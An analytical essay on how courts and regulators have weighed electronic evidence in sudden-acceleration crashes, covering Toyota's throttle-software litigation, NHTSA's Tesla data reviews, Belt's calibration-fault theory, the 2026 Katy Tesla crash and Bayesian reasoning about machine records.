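Philip Koopman, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, testified about how Toyota had developed the software. He told the jury that a safety-critical system should never depend on a single component whose failure can make it unsafe. He also criticised the software for having more than 10,000 global variables, which any part of a program can change. NASA had checked the code against 35 rules from an industry coding standard and found 7,134 violations. Barr checked it against a fuller set and found 81,514.

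This evidence bears on whether Toyota took reasonable care and on how likely the code was to contain serious bugs. It is weak evidence about what caused a particular crash, because other Camrys ran the same software and very few drivers reported a surge.

To connect the software to Bookout's crash, Barr relied on witness evidence that she had been alert and braking, and on another expert's opinion that the car would have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed. Inspections had found no mechanical fault, and photographs showed no sign of a trapped floor mat. Barr acknowledged he could not identify the specific software defect with certainty, and said restarting the car would have erased the evidence. In his opinion, Task X had more likely than not died.

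The plaintiffs' lawyer, Graham Esdale, credited the verdict largely to two skid marks, one 150 feet long from the right rear tyre and one 25 feet long from the left. He told Safety Research & Strategies that they "showed that she was braking", but the consultancy itself attributed the marks to the parking brake. They show that Bookout was trying to stop, but do little to show where her right foot was, because a driver who mistook the accelerator for the brake would also reach for the parking brake.

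In October 2013 the jury awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and $1.5 million to Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which allowed the jury to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum before the jury could do so, and no appeal court reviewed the verdict.

### Two other decisions that month

Two weeks earlier, a Los Angeles jury had found for Toyota in the case of Noriko Uno, who died in a 2006 Camry. *Landmark Trial for Toyota Concludes* (2013), by Toyota's lawyers, Bowman and Brooke, describes the crash. Another driver, Olga Bello, rolled through a stop sign and hit Uno's car. Uno then drove off, travelled the wrong way down a divided road at increasing speed and hit a tree.

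Her family argued that the first collision had wedged her foot with the heel on the accelerator, and that Toyota should have fitted a brake override, which cuts engine power when the driver presses both pedals. Toyota replied that an override would not have prevented the crash, that the ordinary brakes would have stopped the car, and that a medical condition had probably impaired Uno. The jury awarded $10 million against Bello and nothing against Toyota. The verdict does not conflict with Bookout's, because Uno's family did not blame a software bug and the jury never had to decide whether the throttle software could fail by itself.

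Ida St. John's federal case raised the problem of an unidentified bug more directly. St. John was 83 when her 2005 Camry crashed in Georgia in April 2009. *Toyota Loses Bid to Get Acceleration Suit Thrown Out* (Fisk and Callahan, 2013) reports that Toyota asked Judge James Selna for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Toyota argued that her experts could not name a bug that had opened the throttle in her car or point to any trace of one.

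Selna ruled in October 2013 that this did not defeat the claim. A jury could infer a defect from circumstantial evidence, including St. John's account of the crash and expert evidence that the software could open the throttle and escape the failsafes. Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices, & Products* (2013) lists among its authorities an appeal court decision that an expert need not prove every element of a claim, and that weaknesses in the testimony often affect how much weight it deserves.

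Insurance Journal's *Toyota Must Face Trial in Federal Sudden-Acceleration Case* (2013) reports that Selna dismissed the manufacturing-defect and negligence claims and allowed only the design-defect and failure-to-warn claims to continue. He ruled that a jury could hear the case, but did not decide whether the car was defective. The case never reached a jury because Toyota and the plaintiffs in hundreds of injury suits began settlement talks that December.

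Courts in product cases generally allow a defect to be inferred in this way, and the inference is reasonable when the evidence rules out the other likely causes. In a sudden-acceleration case, the main alternative is that the driver pressed the wrong pedal, and a driver's sincere memory of braking cannot rule that out. The inference therefore needs support from video, physical traces or recorded data, but the 2005 Camry recorded no pedal data before a crash.

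### The case against the Bookout verdict

In 2016, David Cummings, a software specialist, published a critical review of Barr's public testimony and slides. He had not seen Toyota's code, and he disclosed that, after he examined the trial materials, several carmakers had hired his company. Readers can still check his argument against Barr's own description of the software, without relying on Cummings's reputation.

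Cummings considered where Bookout's foot could have been when Task X died. If she was pressing the accelerator, moving to the brake would have changed the brake signal, and the monitor chip would have closed the throttle about a fifth of a second later. If she was already braking, Task X would have run many times while she moved her foot from the accelerator to the brake, and would have set the throttle to idle before it died. If her foot was on neither pedal, the throttle would have been at idle, except for a very brief interval after she lifted her foot off the accelerator. In each case the brakes should have stopped the car. Bookout had also testified that she braked to slow down for the exit, so the throttle was probably at idle before the trouble began.

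Barr replied first that the monitor chip's check was not completely reliable, but at trial he gave no specific reason why it would fail, and the check had worked in every test he discussed. His second reply was the ricochet, in which a corruption both kills Task X and writes a large number into the throttle command. That would explain the crash, but Barr identified no bug that would cause both effects, and the plaintiffs' tests had not produced them together.

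NHTSA made similar criticisms in May 2015, when it rejected a petition about surges in Toyota Corollas. It noted that nobody had reproduced task death under real driving conditions, and that stopping Task X artificially had not suddenly opened the throttle or weakened the brakes. It also argued that if Task X were dying on the road, some drivers would report an accelerator that did nothing or an engine that lost power when they braked, but it had found no sign of this in complaints or warranty records. This is a useful test of the theory because even a rare fault should sometimes occur in a harmless form.

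Some of NHTSA's other points have less bearing on Bookout. The agency observed that task death does not fit the usual complaint of a surge in a car park, but Bookout's crash began on a highway exit. It also noted that the Corolla's engine computer came from a different supplier than the Camry's and ran different software. That was a good reason to reject the petition, but it is irrelevant to a Camry.

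On the public evidence, Barr showed that Toyota's protections had serious gaps but, as his critics showed, he did not connect those gaps to this crash. A rare software fault can still be the best explanation if every alternative is rarer. But investigators have documented thousands of pedal errors, most in ordinary driving, while the only documented Task X deaths are ones that engineers caused.

### What Toyota's recorders showed

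Some newer Toyotas recorded pedal use before a crash. In 2010 NHTSA inspected 58 crashed Toyotas whose drivers reported unintended acceleration. It classified 39 of the crashes as pedal misapplication and found one case of a trapped pedal. In its 2015 review of the Corolla complaints, NHTSA attributed 105 reports to pedal misapplication or late braking, but it had supporting recorder data for only 17.

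Reading these recordings correctly takes care. In June 2015 Gopal Raghavan, who had a doctorate in electrical engineering, petitioned NHTSA after his wife's 2009 Lexus surged into some bushes and a fence as she parked. The recorder had saved these readings:

| Seconds before trigger | Speed (mph) | Brake | Accelerator sensor (volts) | Engine speed (rpm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 3.7 | Off | 0.78 | 400 |
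| 3.6 | 3.7 | Off | 0.78 | 400 |
| 2.6 | 3.7 | Off | 0.78 | 400 |
| 1.6 | 3.7 | Off | 0.78 | 800 |
| 0.6 | 5.0 | Off | 2.38 | 1,600 |
| 0 | 8.7 | On | 0.78 | 1,600 |

Raghavan pointed out that the engine speed had doubled 1.6 seconds before the trigger, while the accelerator was still at rest. He also found that the cars in two other Toyota crashes had been moving at the same speed, 3.7 mph, before they surged, and he suspected a shared fault.

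In its reply to petition DP15-005, NHTSA attributed both observations to how the recorder works. The recorder rounds engine speed down to the nearest 400 rpm, so a change from 799 to 800 rpm appears as a doubling. It also rounds road speed down in steps of 2 kilometres per hour, so any speed from about 3.7 to 4.9 mph appears as 3.7. It takes one sample a second from signals that update at different rates. In the Lexus, engine speed updated every 24 milliseconds but the accelerator reading only every 512, so the recording could show the engine responding before it showed the pedal moving. By 0.6 seconds before the trigger, the accelerator reading corresponded to 71% of full travel.

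NHTSA's explanation answers Raghavan's argument, but it also limits what the agency can prove with a recording. In the 2010 Corolla behind the earlier petition, the recorder showed no press of the accelerator during the final surge. NHTSA's laboratory showed that a quick press between samples could produce the same readings, and the agency attributed the crash to the driver. The test showed only that such a press was possible. NHTSA had other evidence that the car was sound, including working brakes and more than 2,000 miles of test driving without a fault, but the recording is consistent with either a press by the driver or a fault in the car.

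Another crash Raghavan cited gives clearer evidence. The driver of a 2009 Camry that went through the front of a hair salon said his foot was on the brake. The first version of Toyota's reading software described the accelerator only as "off", "middle" or "full", and showed it as "off" until 0.7 seconds before the trigger. A later version gave the voltages, which showed small earlier presses and then a jump to 3.71 volts, more than enough for full throttle, with the brake off throughout.

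This recording is evidence against task death in that car, one of the Camrys that Barr described as having substantially similar software. Task X also read the pedal, so its death might freeze the recorded value, but a frozen value would not jump to 3.71 volts and fall back to 1.37. The recording does not rule out false voltages from the pedal sensors themselves, although NASA had found that these would require a precise pair of faults.

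### The $1.2 billion agreement

In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a US criminal investigation. Prosecutors charged the company with wire fraud but deferred the case for three years on condition that it accept an independent monitor. Toyota admitted that it had misled consumers. It had assured the public that it had dealt with the cause of the surges when it knew that floor mats could also trap the accelerator in other models and that some pedals could stick.

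The agreement did not concern the throttle software, and Toyota did not admit to a fault in it, so the $1.2 billion does not prove that Barr was right. Neither does the roughly $1.6 billion that Toyota paid to settle claims over economic losses (Insurance Journal, 2013), because a company can settle a claim without accepting it. Toyota's admissions that it concealed known safety problems are still relevant to how much a court should rely on a manufacturer's unsupported assurances.

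### The conviction of Koua Fong Lee

In June 2006 Koua Fong Lee was driving his family home in Saint Paul, Minnesota, when his 1996 Camry sped up an exit ramp and hit another car. The crash killed a man and his young son, and a girl in their car later died of her injuries. Lee insisted he had been braking. His own lawyer told the jury he must have pressed the accelerator by mistake, and in 2007 the jury convicted him of criminal vehicular homicide. The judge sentenced him to eight years in prison.

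After the Toyota recalls, Lee's new lawyers gathered statements from other owners who described similar surges. In August 2010 a judge ordered a new trial, partly because of that evidence and partly because of how Lee's first lawyer had defended him. Prosecutors dropped the case, and Lee was released after about two and a half years in prison.

Lee's car had a mechanical throttle, so neither NASA's study nor Barr's theory applies to it. In the civil trial, the plaintiffs' expert blamed plastic pulleys in the throttle linkage, which he said could stick when hot. Toyota said Lee had pressed the wrong pedal. In 2015 a federal jury put 60% of the fault on Toyota and 40% on Lee, and awarded about $11 million to him, his passengers and the victims' families. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017.

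The civil jury still found Lee partly at fault, and it applied a lower standard of proof than a criminal jury does. But its finding that the car was mostly to blame is hard to reconcile with an eight-year sentence. The physical evidence about the throttle had been in the car since 2006, and the criminal jury never heard the argument that the Camry was defective.

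## Do Tesla's records show who pressed the accelerator?

The 2005 Camry saved no pedal data from before a crash. A Tesla saves this data in both the vehicle log and the EDR, so investigators often know the accelerator reading but still have to decide whether a foot produced it. NHTSA treats the reading as the physical position of the pedal, while Ronald Belt argues that the car's electronics can produce the same reading when nobody is touching the accelerator.

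### From the pedal to the motor

Outsiders know Tesla's circuits mainly from two accounts. NHTSA described the safeguards when it denied Brian Sparks's petition in 2021, relying partly on design information from Tesla. *Tesla Model 3 Susceptibility to Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (Belt, 2023) reconstructs the Model 3's circuit from the work of Damien Maguire, an Irish engineer who had probed a Tesla drive unit.

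Two sensors measure the angle of the accelerator pedal. As the pedal goes from fully released to fully pressed, one sensor's voltage rises from 0.68 to 4.0 volts and the other's rises from 0.34 to 2.0 volts. The second voltage should always be half the first, so a fault in one sensor would normally change that ratio. The sensors also have separate power and ground connections, so one bad wire should not affect both.

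The voltages travel to the drive inverter, which controls the power to the motor. According to Belt, two analogue-to-digital converters inside a single chip turn the voltages into numbers. The software checks that each number is within its normal range and that one is twice the other. It then converts each into a percentage of pedal travel, checks that the two percentages agree to within 10%, and combines them into a single figure.

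The software uses that figure to calculate how much torque to request from the motor. The inverter also sends pedal data to the vehicle log and to the airbag computer, which contains the EDR.

The motor command, the log and the EDR therefore depend on the same pedal sensors, the same converters and any correction the software applies to the converters' output. A fault at any of these steps would put the same false number in all three places.

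Tesla also fits a second processor, the pedal monitor. It checks both sensor signals, calculates the torque independently, and can shut off the inverter if the torque that the motor produces does not match the command. If the monitor has its own converters and reference voltage, a fault in the main converters would cause a mismatch and cut the power. If it uses the main converters, it would calculate the same wrong torque and detect nothing. NHTSA's description does not specify which arrangement Tesla uses. Belt assumes that the monitor's checks run in the same chip as the converters, but he had no design documents from Tesla to confirm this.

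### What NHTSA found in the crash data

In *Motor Vehicle Defect Petition to Recall All Tesla Vehicles*, Sparks (2019) asked for a recall because of the number of sudden acceleration complaints. He counted 109 in about 757,000 vehicle-years of Tesla use, or 14 per 100,000, compared with about one per 100,000 for a group of other cars. He chose the comparison models himself. The higher Tesla rate could reflect a defect, controls that encourage mistakes, strong acceleration that turns small mistakes into crashes, or owners who are readier to complain.

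NHTSA examined 217 crashes and set six aside as unrelated to sudden acceleration. One of the six involved a car that had stopped behind another at a red light with adaptive cruise control on and then moved unexpectedly. By excluding it, NHTSA limited its findings mostly to cars under a driver's direct control, so those findings are little help when software is driving.

The agency had EDR, log or video data for just over half of the crashes, and the share was similar in every type of place:

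| Place | Crashes | Data reviewed | Share with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking lot | 114 | 61 | 54% |
| Driveway | 46 | 26 | 57% |
| Traffic light | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Parking garage | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| Elsewhere | 25 | 13 | 52% |

All 211 crashes that NHTSA counted as sudden acceleration happened where a driver would expect to brake, and 86% were in car parks, driveways and similar places away from traffic. Almost all were over within three seconds. Where NHTSA had data, the accelerator reading reached 85% or more in 97% of the crashes, and the final press began within two seconds of impact in 97%. The records show no braking in 90%, and in the rest, braking began less than a second before impact.

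This is what pedal misapplication should look like, since a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will push it hard and won't be pressing the brake. A fault could also raise the accelerator reading, but it would not explain the brake data so easily. The brakes are hydraulic and independent of the motor controls. If the driver presses the brake after the accelerator reading rises, the software cuts the torque to zero. If the driver is already braking when the reading rises, the software limits the torque, and 19 to 38 pounds of force on the brake pedal should hold the car still.

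A driver who was braking firmly when a false reading appeared should therefore have been able to stop, and the records should show the braking. The 90% figure is good evidence against drivers who say they were on the brake throughout. It is weaker evidence against a driver whose foot was on neither pedal, because that driver might have had less than two seconds to react.

NHTSA found no crash in which the motor produced power without a matching pedal reading. If such a fault had caused 2.5% of the crashes, a random sample of 118 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. These faults are therefore probably rare or absent, if the crashes with data resemble those without. NHTSA did not explain why data were unavailable for 80 crashes.

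About half of the crashes happened in the driver's first six months with the car. This is some evidence of driver error, because a random electrical fault should not become rarer as the driver gains experience. But Tesla's sales were growing fast, so many of its drivers were new, and NHTSA did not publish the share of all Tesla drivers who were in their first six months.

The agency also asked for the repair histories of 204 cars. Only two had a diagnosed fault in the pedal, motor-control or brake systems. One was the car whose pedal assembly had probably broken during the crash. Its software cut the torque within 0.04 seconds of detecting the damage. In the other, the software cut the power because of an inverter fault, and the car did not speed up. These cases show that the safeguards work when the software detects a fault, but not what happens when it mistakes a fault for a normal pedal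 press.

NHTSA listed eight analyses, all of them reviews of crash data, designs, theories or repair records. It did not report testing a car or reading Tesla's source code, though NASA had done both when it investigated Toyota. NHTSA also said there was no evidence of a design factor that made pedal errors more likely, but it had not compared Tesla's crash or complaint rates with those of other makes, where such evidence would probably appear.

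### The driveway crash of May 2019

NHTSA's most detailed reconstruction is of complaint 11206155, the Model 3 that hit the wall of its owner's house. It used the log, the EDR report and a video from the car's front camera. The times are approximate:

| Seconds before impact | What the data show |
|---|---|
| 7 | The car finishes a right turn and the steering straightens |
| 7 to 6 | The driver releases the accelerator and the motor begins to slow the car |
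| 5 | The car starts to turn right towards the driveway |
| 2 | The accelerator reading starts to rise from 0% and reaches 88% in about a second |
| 0.9 | The accelerator reading is back at 0% |
| 0.4 | The driver presses the brake |
| 0.2 | Anti-lock braking starts, with the car within about five feet of the wall |
| 0 | The car hits the stone pillar between the garage doors |

The half-second gap between the end of the accelerator reading and the start of braking is consistent with a driver realising her mistake, since a foot has to leave the accelerator before it can reach the brake. A false accelerator reading could also have ended just before she braked, but only by coincidence. Comparing these timings across all the crashes with late braking would be a useful test, but NHTSA did not publish them.

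The EDR report showed no braking. But the log contained a crash alert in which the airbag computer, which contains the EDR, had repeated the brake signal. The brake entry was therefore lost either when the EDR saved its data or when software produced the report. An investigator with only the EDR report would have concluded that the driver never braked.

NHTSA said this was the only crash it reviewed in which the log showed braking at impact and the EDR did not. That is reassuring for crashes with both records, but the agency did not say how many of those it reviewed. For crashes with only an EDR report, it could have missed late braking in the same way.

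The same report contained the reversed acceleration figures that misled Belt. They made the car seem to slow as the accelerator reading climbed and to speed up after the reading had returned to zero. NHTSA noticed the same error in reports from several other Model 3 crashes.

### Belt's theories of 2018 and 2020

Belt theorized in 2020 that a faulty brake light switch made the stability control system request a large torque when the driver braked. He believed this caused more than 70% of sudden acceleration in Teslas. The missing brake entry may have encouraged him to suspect the switch. NHTSA answered that stability control in these cars cannot request forward torque and that the log showed the brake switch working. Belt's theory also required the car to veer left, but the video showed it turning right until it hit the pillar.

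Belt's 2018 theory had an even weaker basis. A Tesla engineer described the log of a different crash to the driver over the phone, the driver passed the description to Belt, and Belt drew a graph from it. In the graph, the accelerator reading jumped up and down in straight-sided steps, which he thought no foot could produce. He blamed a fault in the motor speed sensor, which he believed shared a power supply with the pedal sensors.

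NHTSA replied that the log recorded the pedal position only once a second, which is not often enough to show whether a change was gradual or abrupt. It also said that the pedal and motor speed sensors have different power regulators. The agency relied on Tesla for the second point, but Belt himself, in a 2023 account based on Maguire's probing, described separate regulators for the two pedal sensors. That contradicts at least part of his earlier assumption.

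A phone summary is a poor substitute for the log itself. Sparks quotes the owner of a 2016 Model X in Florida who received two conflicting accounts of his crash from Tesla. A service manager told him by phone that the accelerator had reached 87% and the car 20 mph. A later letter said 100% and 14 mph. The manager may have misread the data, or the owner may have misheard, but the owner could not check either account without the log.

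### The calibration theory

Belt's third theory is more serious because it targets a step that the motor command, the log and the EDR all share. A converter produces a count, which the software has to turn back into a voltage. Belt argues that it does this by measuring a reference of 1.65 volts and comparing the counts:

pedal voltage = pedal count × (1.65 ÷ reference count).

If the reference drops at the moment when the converter measures it, the reference count will be too low. The software will then multiply every pedal reading by too large a number until it measures the reference again. The sensors produce some voltage even with the pedal up, so multiplying those voltages can imitate a press:

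| Reference voltage when measured | Multiplier | First sensor (volts) | Second sensor (volts) | Apparent pedal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0% |
| 0.83 | 2 | 1.36 | 0.68 | about 20% |
| 0.55 | 3 | 2.04 | 1.02 | about 40% |
| 0.33 | 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 | about 80% |
| 0.28 | 5.9 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 100% |

The first sensor's voltage is twice the second's in every row, so the check that compares them would pass. The log and the EDR would record a driver flooring the accelerator.

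Belt suggests that the power-steering motor causes the voltage drop. When the driver turns the wheel sharply at low speed, the motor briefly draws a large current from the car's 12-volt supply. He cites a 2018 recall of more than a million General Motors vehicles in which low-speed turns could pull the supply below 8.8 volts. The recall is evidence that such dips happen, though in those vehicles they caused a temporary loss of power steering. His explanation also fits NHTSA's finding that most of the Tesla crashes involved a lot of steering. But drivers steer a lot whenever they park, so pedal errors would show the same pattern.

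The theory depends on the purpose of the 1.65-volt signal, which Belt inferred. Maguire's first map of the chip labelled the pin as a measurement of the 12-volt supply, and a revised map in March 2023 left it undefined. Belt reasoned that a signal connected to all four converters could only be there to calibrate them. But his table of the chip's inputs shows that the motor's current sensors read 1.65 volts at zero current. The chip might measure the signal only as a zero reference for those sensors, in which case a dip would not affect the pedal readings.

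Real recordings are also hard to fit to the theory. A calibration error should make the reading jump and stay at the new level until the next calibration. In the two EDR recordings that Belt examined, the reading rose slowly for about 0.8 seconds and then climbed quickly to its peak. To explain this, he added a smoothing filter and assumed that the car had calibrated repeatedly, about 0.8 seconds apart, with a deeper dip each time.

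That makes the fault much less likely. Belt estimates that a dip lasts about 100 millionths of a second. If calibrations are 0.8 seconds apart, a single dip at a random moment between them has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of coinciding with the next measurement. The chance of this happening twice in a row is about 1 in 64 million. Frequent or longer dips would make the fault more likely, but Belt did not show that they occur in a Tesla. To explain longer surges, he says elsewhere that calibrations may be minutes apart, which is hard to reconcile with an interval of 0.8 seconds.

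Belt thought it implausible that two drivers in different situations would press the pedal so similarly. But Schmidt's account of pedal errors, in which the driver presses harder when the car fails to slow, predicts this shape.

The brake data are also a problem for this theory. In Belt's own diagram, the brake switch signals reach the inverter as on-or-off inputs that bypass the converters. A calibration fault would therefore not affect the brake record, which contradicts most drivers who say they were braking. The theory could still apply to a driver whose foot was off both pedals.

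### The missing test and the 2023 petition

Belt proposed a direct test in which an engineer would disconnect the 1.65-volt pin from the circuit board, attach a wire to it and control the pin's voltage from outside. If lowering the voltage to 0.28 volts made the pedal reading jump to 100% with the pedal released, Belt would be right about the pin and about the failure of the safety checks. If nothing happened, the theory would be wrong. A positive result would not show that the pin's voltage drops this way on the road, just as stopping a task in a Camry did not show that tasks stop by themselves.

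In a letter to NHTSA on 12 May 2023, Belt said he had not run the test because of the cost of the circuit board. It is unclear whether anyone has run it since. Until someone makes the fault happen in a Tesla, the theory describes a possible failure, with little evidence that it has caused a crash.

Belt also suggested that Tesla's software could gather evidence from ordinary cars by rejecting any reference measurement that was too low, taking a new one, and counting how often this happened. Many large dips would support the theory, and finding no rejections across the fleet would be strong evidence against it. If, as Belt believes, the log and the EDR store only the corrected pedal reading, they can't provide this evidence now.

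NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023) records that the agency opened Belt's petition as DP23-002 on 29 June 2023, covering an estimated 1.8 million Teslas from model years 2013 to 2023. The denial of 4 December 2026 that Lee-Jones reported is almost certainly the decision on this petition, not on the separate Lakafossis petition about driver habits, because it concerned an alleged electronics fault. The estimate of affected cars had by then risen to 2.2 million. The decision rejects Belt's theory only as an explanation of the incidents reviewed, so it does not rule out that the circuit could fail in this way.

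### The Katy crash

In the Katy crash of June 2026, the software was driving before the accelerator reading rose. FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* cites court records saying that investigators downloaded video, speed and pedal data from the car with the driver's consent. As the car approached a junction, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) signalled and began to steer left. The accelerator then went down, the wheel turned right, and the car headed for the house. The accelerator reading reached 100% within six seconds, and the car was doing 73 mph before it hit the kerb.

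The driver had been delivering food. According to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), he told police that he changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out". The arrest affidavit says that nobody pressed the brake in the minute before the crash. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) adds that investigators found no mechanical fault in the car, no alcohol or street drugs in the driver's system and no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack.

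Tesla gave its account before federal investigators did. ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of artificial intelligence, posted the 100% accelerator figure and the speed online, and said the accelerator was still down after the crash. The NTSB agreed in its preliminary note of 15 July that the driver had overridden the software with the accelerator. Tesla and the county sheriff's office are both parties to the NTSB's investigation. The note is the latest finding the NTSB is known to have published on the crash, and it leaves the probable cause open.

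The NTSB based its statement on electronic data from the car, so "the driver overrode the system" is partly an interpretation of a pedal reading. Belt has argued that the calibration fault he proposes could look like an override while Autopilot is on. Nothing published about Katy points to such a fault, and Belt has not yet shown that it can happen. But an inspection for mechanical faults would not detect it, and agreement between the log and the EDR would not rule it out. Evidence that does not depend on the pedal sensors, such as a shoe mark or footwell video, would be a better check.

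### What an override or a disengagement proves

Pressing the accelerator does not always turn the software off. Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) compares the Katy crash with the Benavides case, in which a jury found against Tesla in 2025 even though the driver had been pressing the accelerator. Evidence in that trial showed that an accelerator press overrode Autopilot's speed control but left its steering and emergency braking on. The Marquette writer was not sure whether Full Self-Driving works the same way.

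This matters for Katy because the public evidence does not show who or what turned the wheel right. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) accurately reports the NTSB's finding about the accelerator, but the headline says a human was steering, which the NTSB did not say. The driver could have turned the wheel, or the software could have changed course after the car sped up. The published findings also do not show whether emergency braking or Tesla's software for countering pedal errors was available and activated.

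In a disengagement, unlike an override, the system stops controlling the car. If this happens just before impact, the driver may get control too late to prevent the crash. Suppose that software is driving a car at 60 mph towards an obstacle and switches off one second before impact, when the car is 88 feet away. Even if the driver brakes instantly and hard, at 0.8 g, the car needs about 150 feet to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would hit the obstacle before touching the brake. A company could truthfully report that the system was off at impact, but that would not show that the driver caused the crash or could have prevented it.

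The driver may have caused the disengagement by braking or grabbing the wheel to escape a danger the software created. Investigators therefore need to know what the software was doing before it disengaged, and whether it warned the driver in time. A late disengagement does not clear the driver either, because a supervising driver may have had plenty of time to notice the danger before the system switched off.

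At Katy, the car accelerated for several seconds, so a conscious driver would have had time to lift his foot. If the pedal reading is correct, this is stronger evidence against him than a last-second disengagement would be. But it does not show whether he pressed the accelerator deliberately, pressed it by mistake, or pushed it with his leg while unconscious. The tests make some medical causes less likely, but people can faint or fall asleep without leaving any trace in such tests. An accelerator that stayed down after the crash fits all three explanations.

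The difference matters for the criminal charge. KPRC's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Katy area home* (2026) reports that investigators believe the driver "recklessly caused" the death. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* gives the possible sentence as two to 20 years. An accelerator reading of 100% alone does not prove recklessness, because an unconscious driver could produce the same reading. Investigators also found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid". These could help explain why a driver would press the accelerator to speed the car up, but they are weak evidence that he knowingly held it down until the car hit the house.

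The victim's family alleges in its lawsuit that both the driver and Tesla were negligent. Its lawyers told FOX 26 Houston that they intended to obtain and analyse the car's "collision snapshot", the data a Tesla sends to the company's servers after a serious crash. For the claim against Tesla, the most useful data may be the record of what the software did after the accelerator went down and whether it had detected that the driver was no longer supervising.

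## How much should a court trust a machine's own record?

The Katy prosecution may depend heavily on one figure, an accelerator reading of 100%. To weigh it, a court needs to know how often a driver flooring the pedal would produce that reading, and how often a faulty car would. The second number is harder to find, and neither NASA nor NHTSA estimated it. British courts in effect assumed the equivalent number was zero when they convicted hundreds of people on data from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting system.

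### How much a record should change the odds

Bayes' theorem, a standard result in probability, gives the rule for weighing a record. The odds here are those of operator error against machine fault:

odds after the record = odds before it × (chance of the record if the operator erred ÷ chance of the record if the machine failed).

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. In a hypothetical case, 99 of every 100 similar crashes come from a driver pressing the wrong pedal, so the court starts at 99 to 1 for driver error. The machine records a high accelerator reading in 97% of wrong-pedal crashes and 1% of crashes caused by machine faults. A high reading is therefore 97 times as likely under driver error, and it raises the odds to 99 × 97, or about 9,600 to 1.

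The 1% figure leaves out common-cause faults, which themselves produce the high reading. If half of all machine faults are common-cause and always produce a high reading, the chance of one after a fault is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 50.5%. A high reading is then less than twice as likely after driver error as after a machine fault, so the odds of driver error rise only to about 190 to 1. If every fault is common-cause, the odds fall slightly to 96 to 1, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the starting odds.

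| Share of faults that are common-cause | Chance of a high reading after a fault | Likelihood ratio | Odds of driver error, starting at 99 to 1 | Odds of driver error, starting at 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 97 | about 9,600 to 1 | 97 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 49 | about 4,800 to 1 | 49 to 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 11% | 8.9 | about 880 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Half | 50.5% | 1.9 | about 190 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
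| All | 100% | 0.97 | 96 to 1 | about even |

Even a small share of common-cause faults greatly weakens the record. It loses half its weight if one fault in 100 is common-cause, and about nine-tenths if one in ten is. A manufacturer that wants a court to treat its record as nearly conclusive therefore has to show that such faults are a tiny share of the ways its cars can fail. Evidence that its cars rarely fail is also useful, but it belongs in the starting odds.

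Driver error stays far more likely than not in every row that starts at 99 to 1. The last column applies to a driver whose other evidence has brought the odds to even. If no faults are common-cause, the log should still be enough to reject that driver's claim. If half are, there is about a one-in-three chance that the car was at fault. That is too low for the driver to win a civil case, but far too high to convict the driver of a crime.

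By the same arithmetic, a second recording may add little. A court that treated the EDR and the vehicle log as independent would multiply by 97 twice and reach about 930,000 to 1. But both depend on the same pedal sensors, so if half of faults are common-cause, the odds stay close to 190 to 1 however many copies the manufacturer produces.

Outside video can move the odds much further. Suppose again that video shows steady brake lights in 80% of real faults and 2% of pedal errors. Footage of steady lights then divides the odds of driver error by 40. A court that started at 190 to 1 would drop to about 5 to 1, but one that started at 9,600 to 1 would still be at 240 to 1. Overrating the log can therefore lead a court to dismiss good evidence that the log is wrong.

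Stephen Mason, a legal writer on electronic evidence, advised the British government on computer evidence in 2025. In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), he doubted that another adviser's use of Bayes' theorem helped. Courts seldom have reliable numbers to put into it, and a precise answer from guessed inputs can mislead a jury. Even without exact figures, the theorem is useful because it shows which number the manufacturer's expert should have to defend.

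### When the starting odds come from the same kind of record

The 99 to 1 odds in the example would usually come from earlier investigations. Suppose investigators attributed a crash to the driver whenever the accelerator reading was high. For 1,000 crashes with high readings, they would report 1,000 pedal errors whether 10 or 100 of the crashes were actually common-cause faults. A court that took its starting odds from those reports and then added the log in the case before it would be relying twice on the assumption that a high reading means driver error.

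Some of the best-known figures have this weakness. South Korea's forensic laboratory blamed the driver in all 321 cases it could analyse, relying mainly on EDR data. The 97% in the example matches the share of high readings in NHTSA's Tesla data. The agency attributed those crashes to pedal error partly because of those readings.

A court can check the pedal sensors' record against patterns in evidence that doesn't come from those sensors. NHTSA's Tesla data include two such patterns, in where the crashes happened and in how inexperienced the drivers were. Both count against a random fault, but less against a fault that parking itself could trigger.

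Researchers could check the log directly by comparing it with video of the driver's feet. They could fit footwell cameras to a large fleet and examine every crash with a high accelerator reading, whatever the driver said afterwards. If the foot was on the accelerator in all of the first 30 crashes, the true share of false readings could still be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level. To support starting odds of 99 to 1, the researchers would need about 300 such crashes without an exception. They would also need to repeat this for cars with different pedal circuits. Outside video of brake lights is easier to collect, but it can only test whether the driver was braking, so it would miss a false reading while the driver's foot was off both pedals.

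### The English presumption that computers work

English courts start by assuming that a machine's record is reliable. In *Tingle Jacobs v Kennedy*, a 1964 case about a road collision, the Court of Appeal said that judges should presume that traffic lights were working properly unless there was evidence that they were not. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, restated the general rule in 1997 and meant it to include computers. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) quotes the Commission's wording, that courts will "presume that mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there is contrary evidence.

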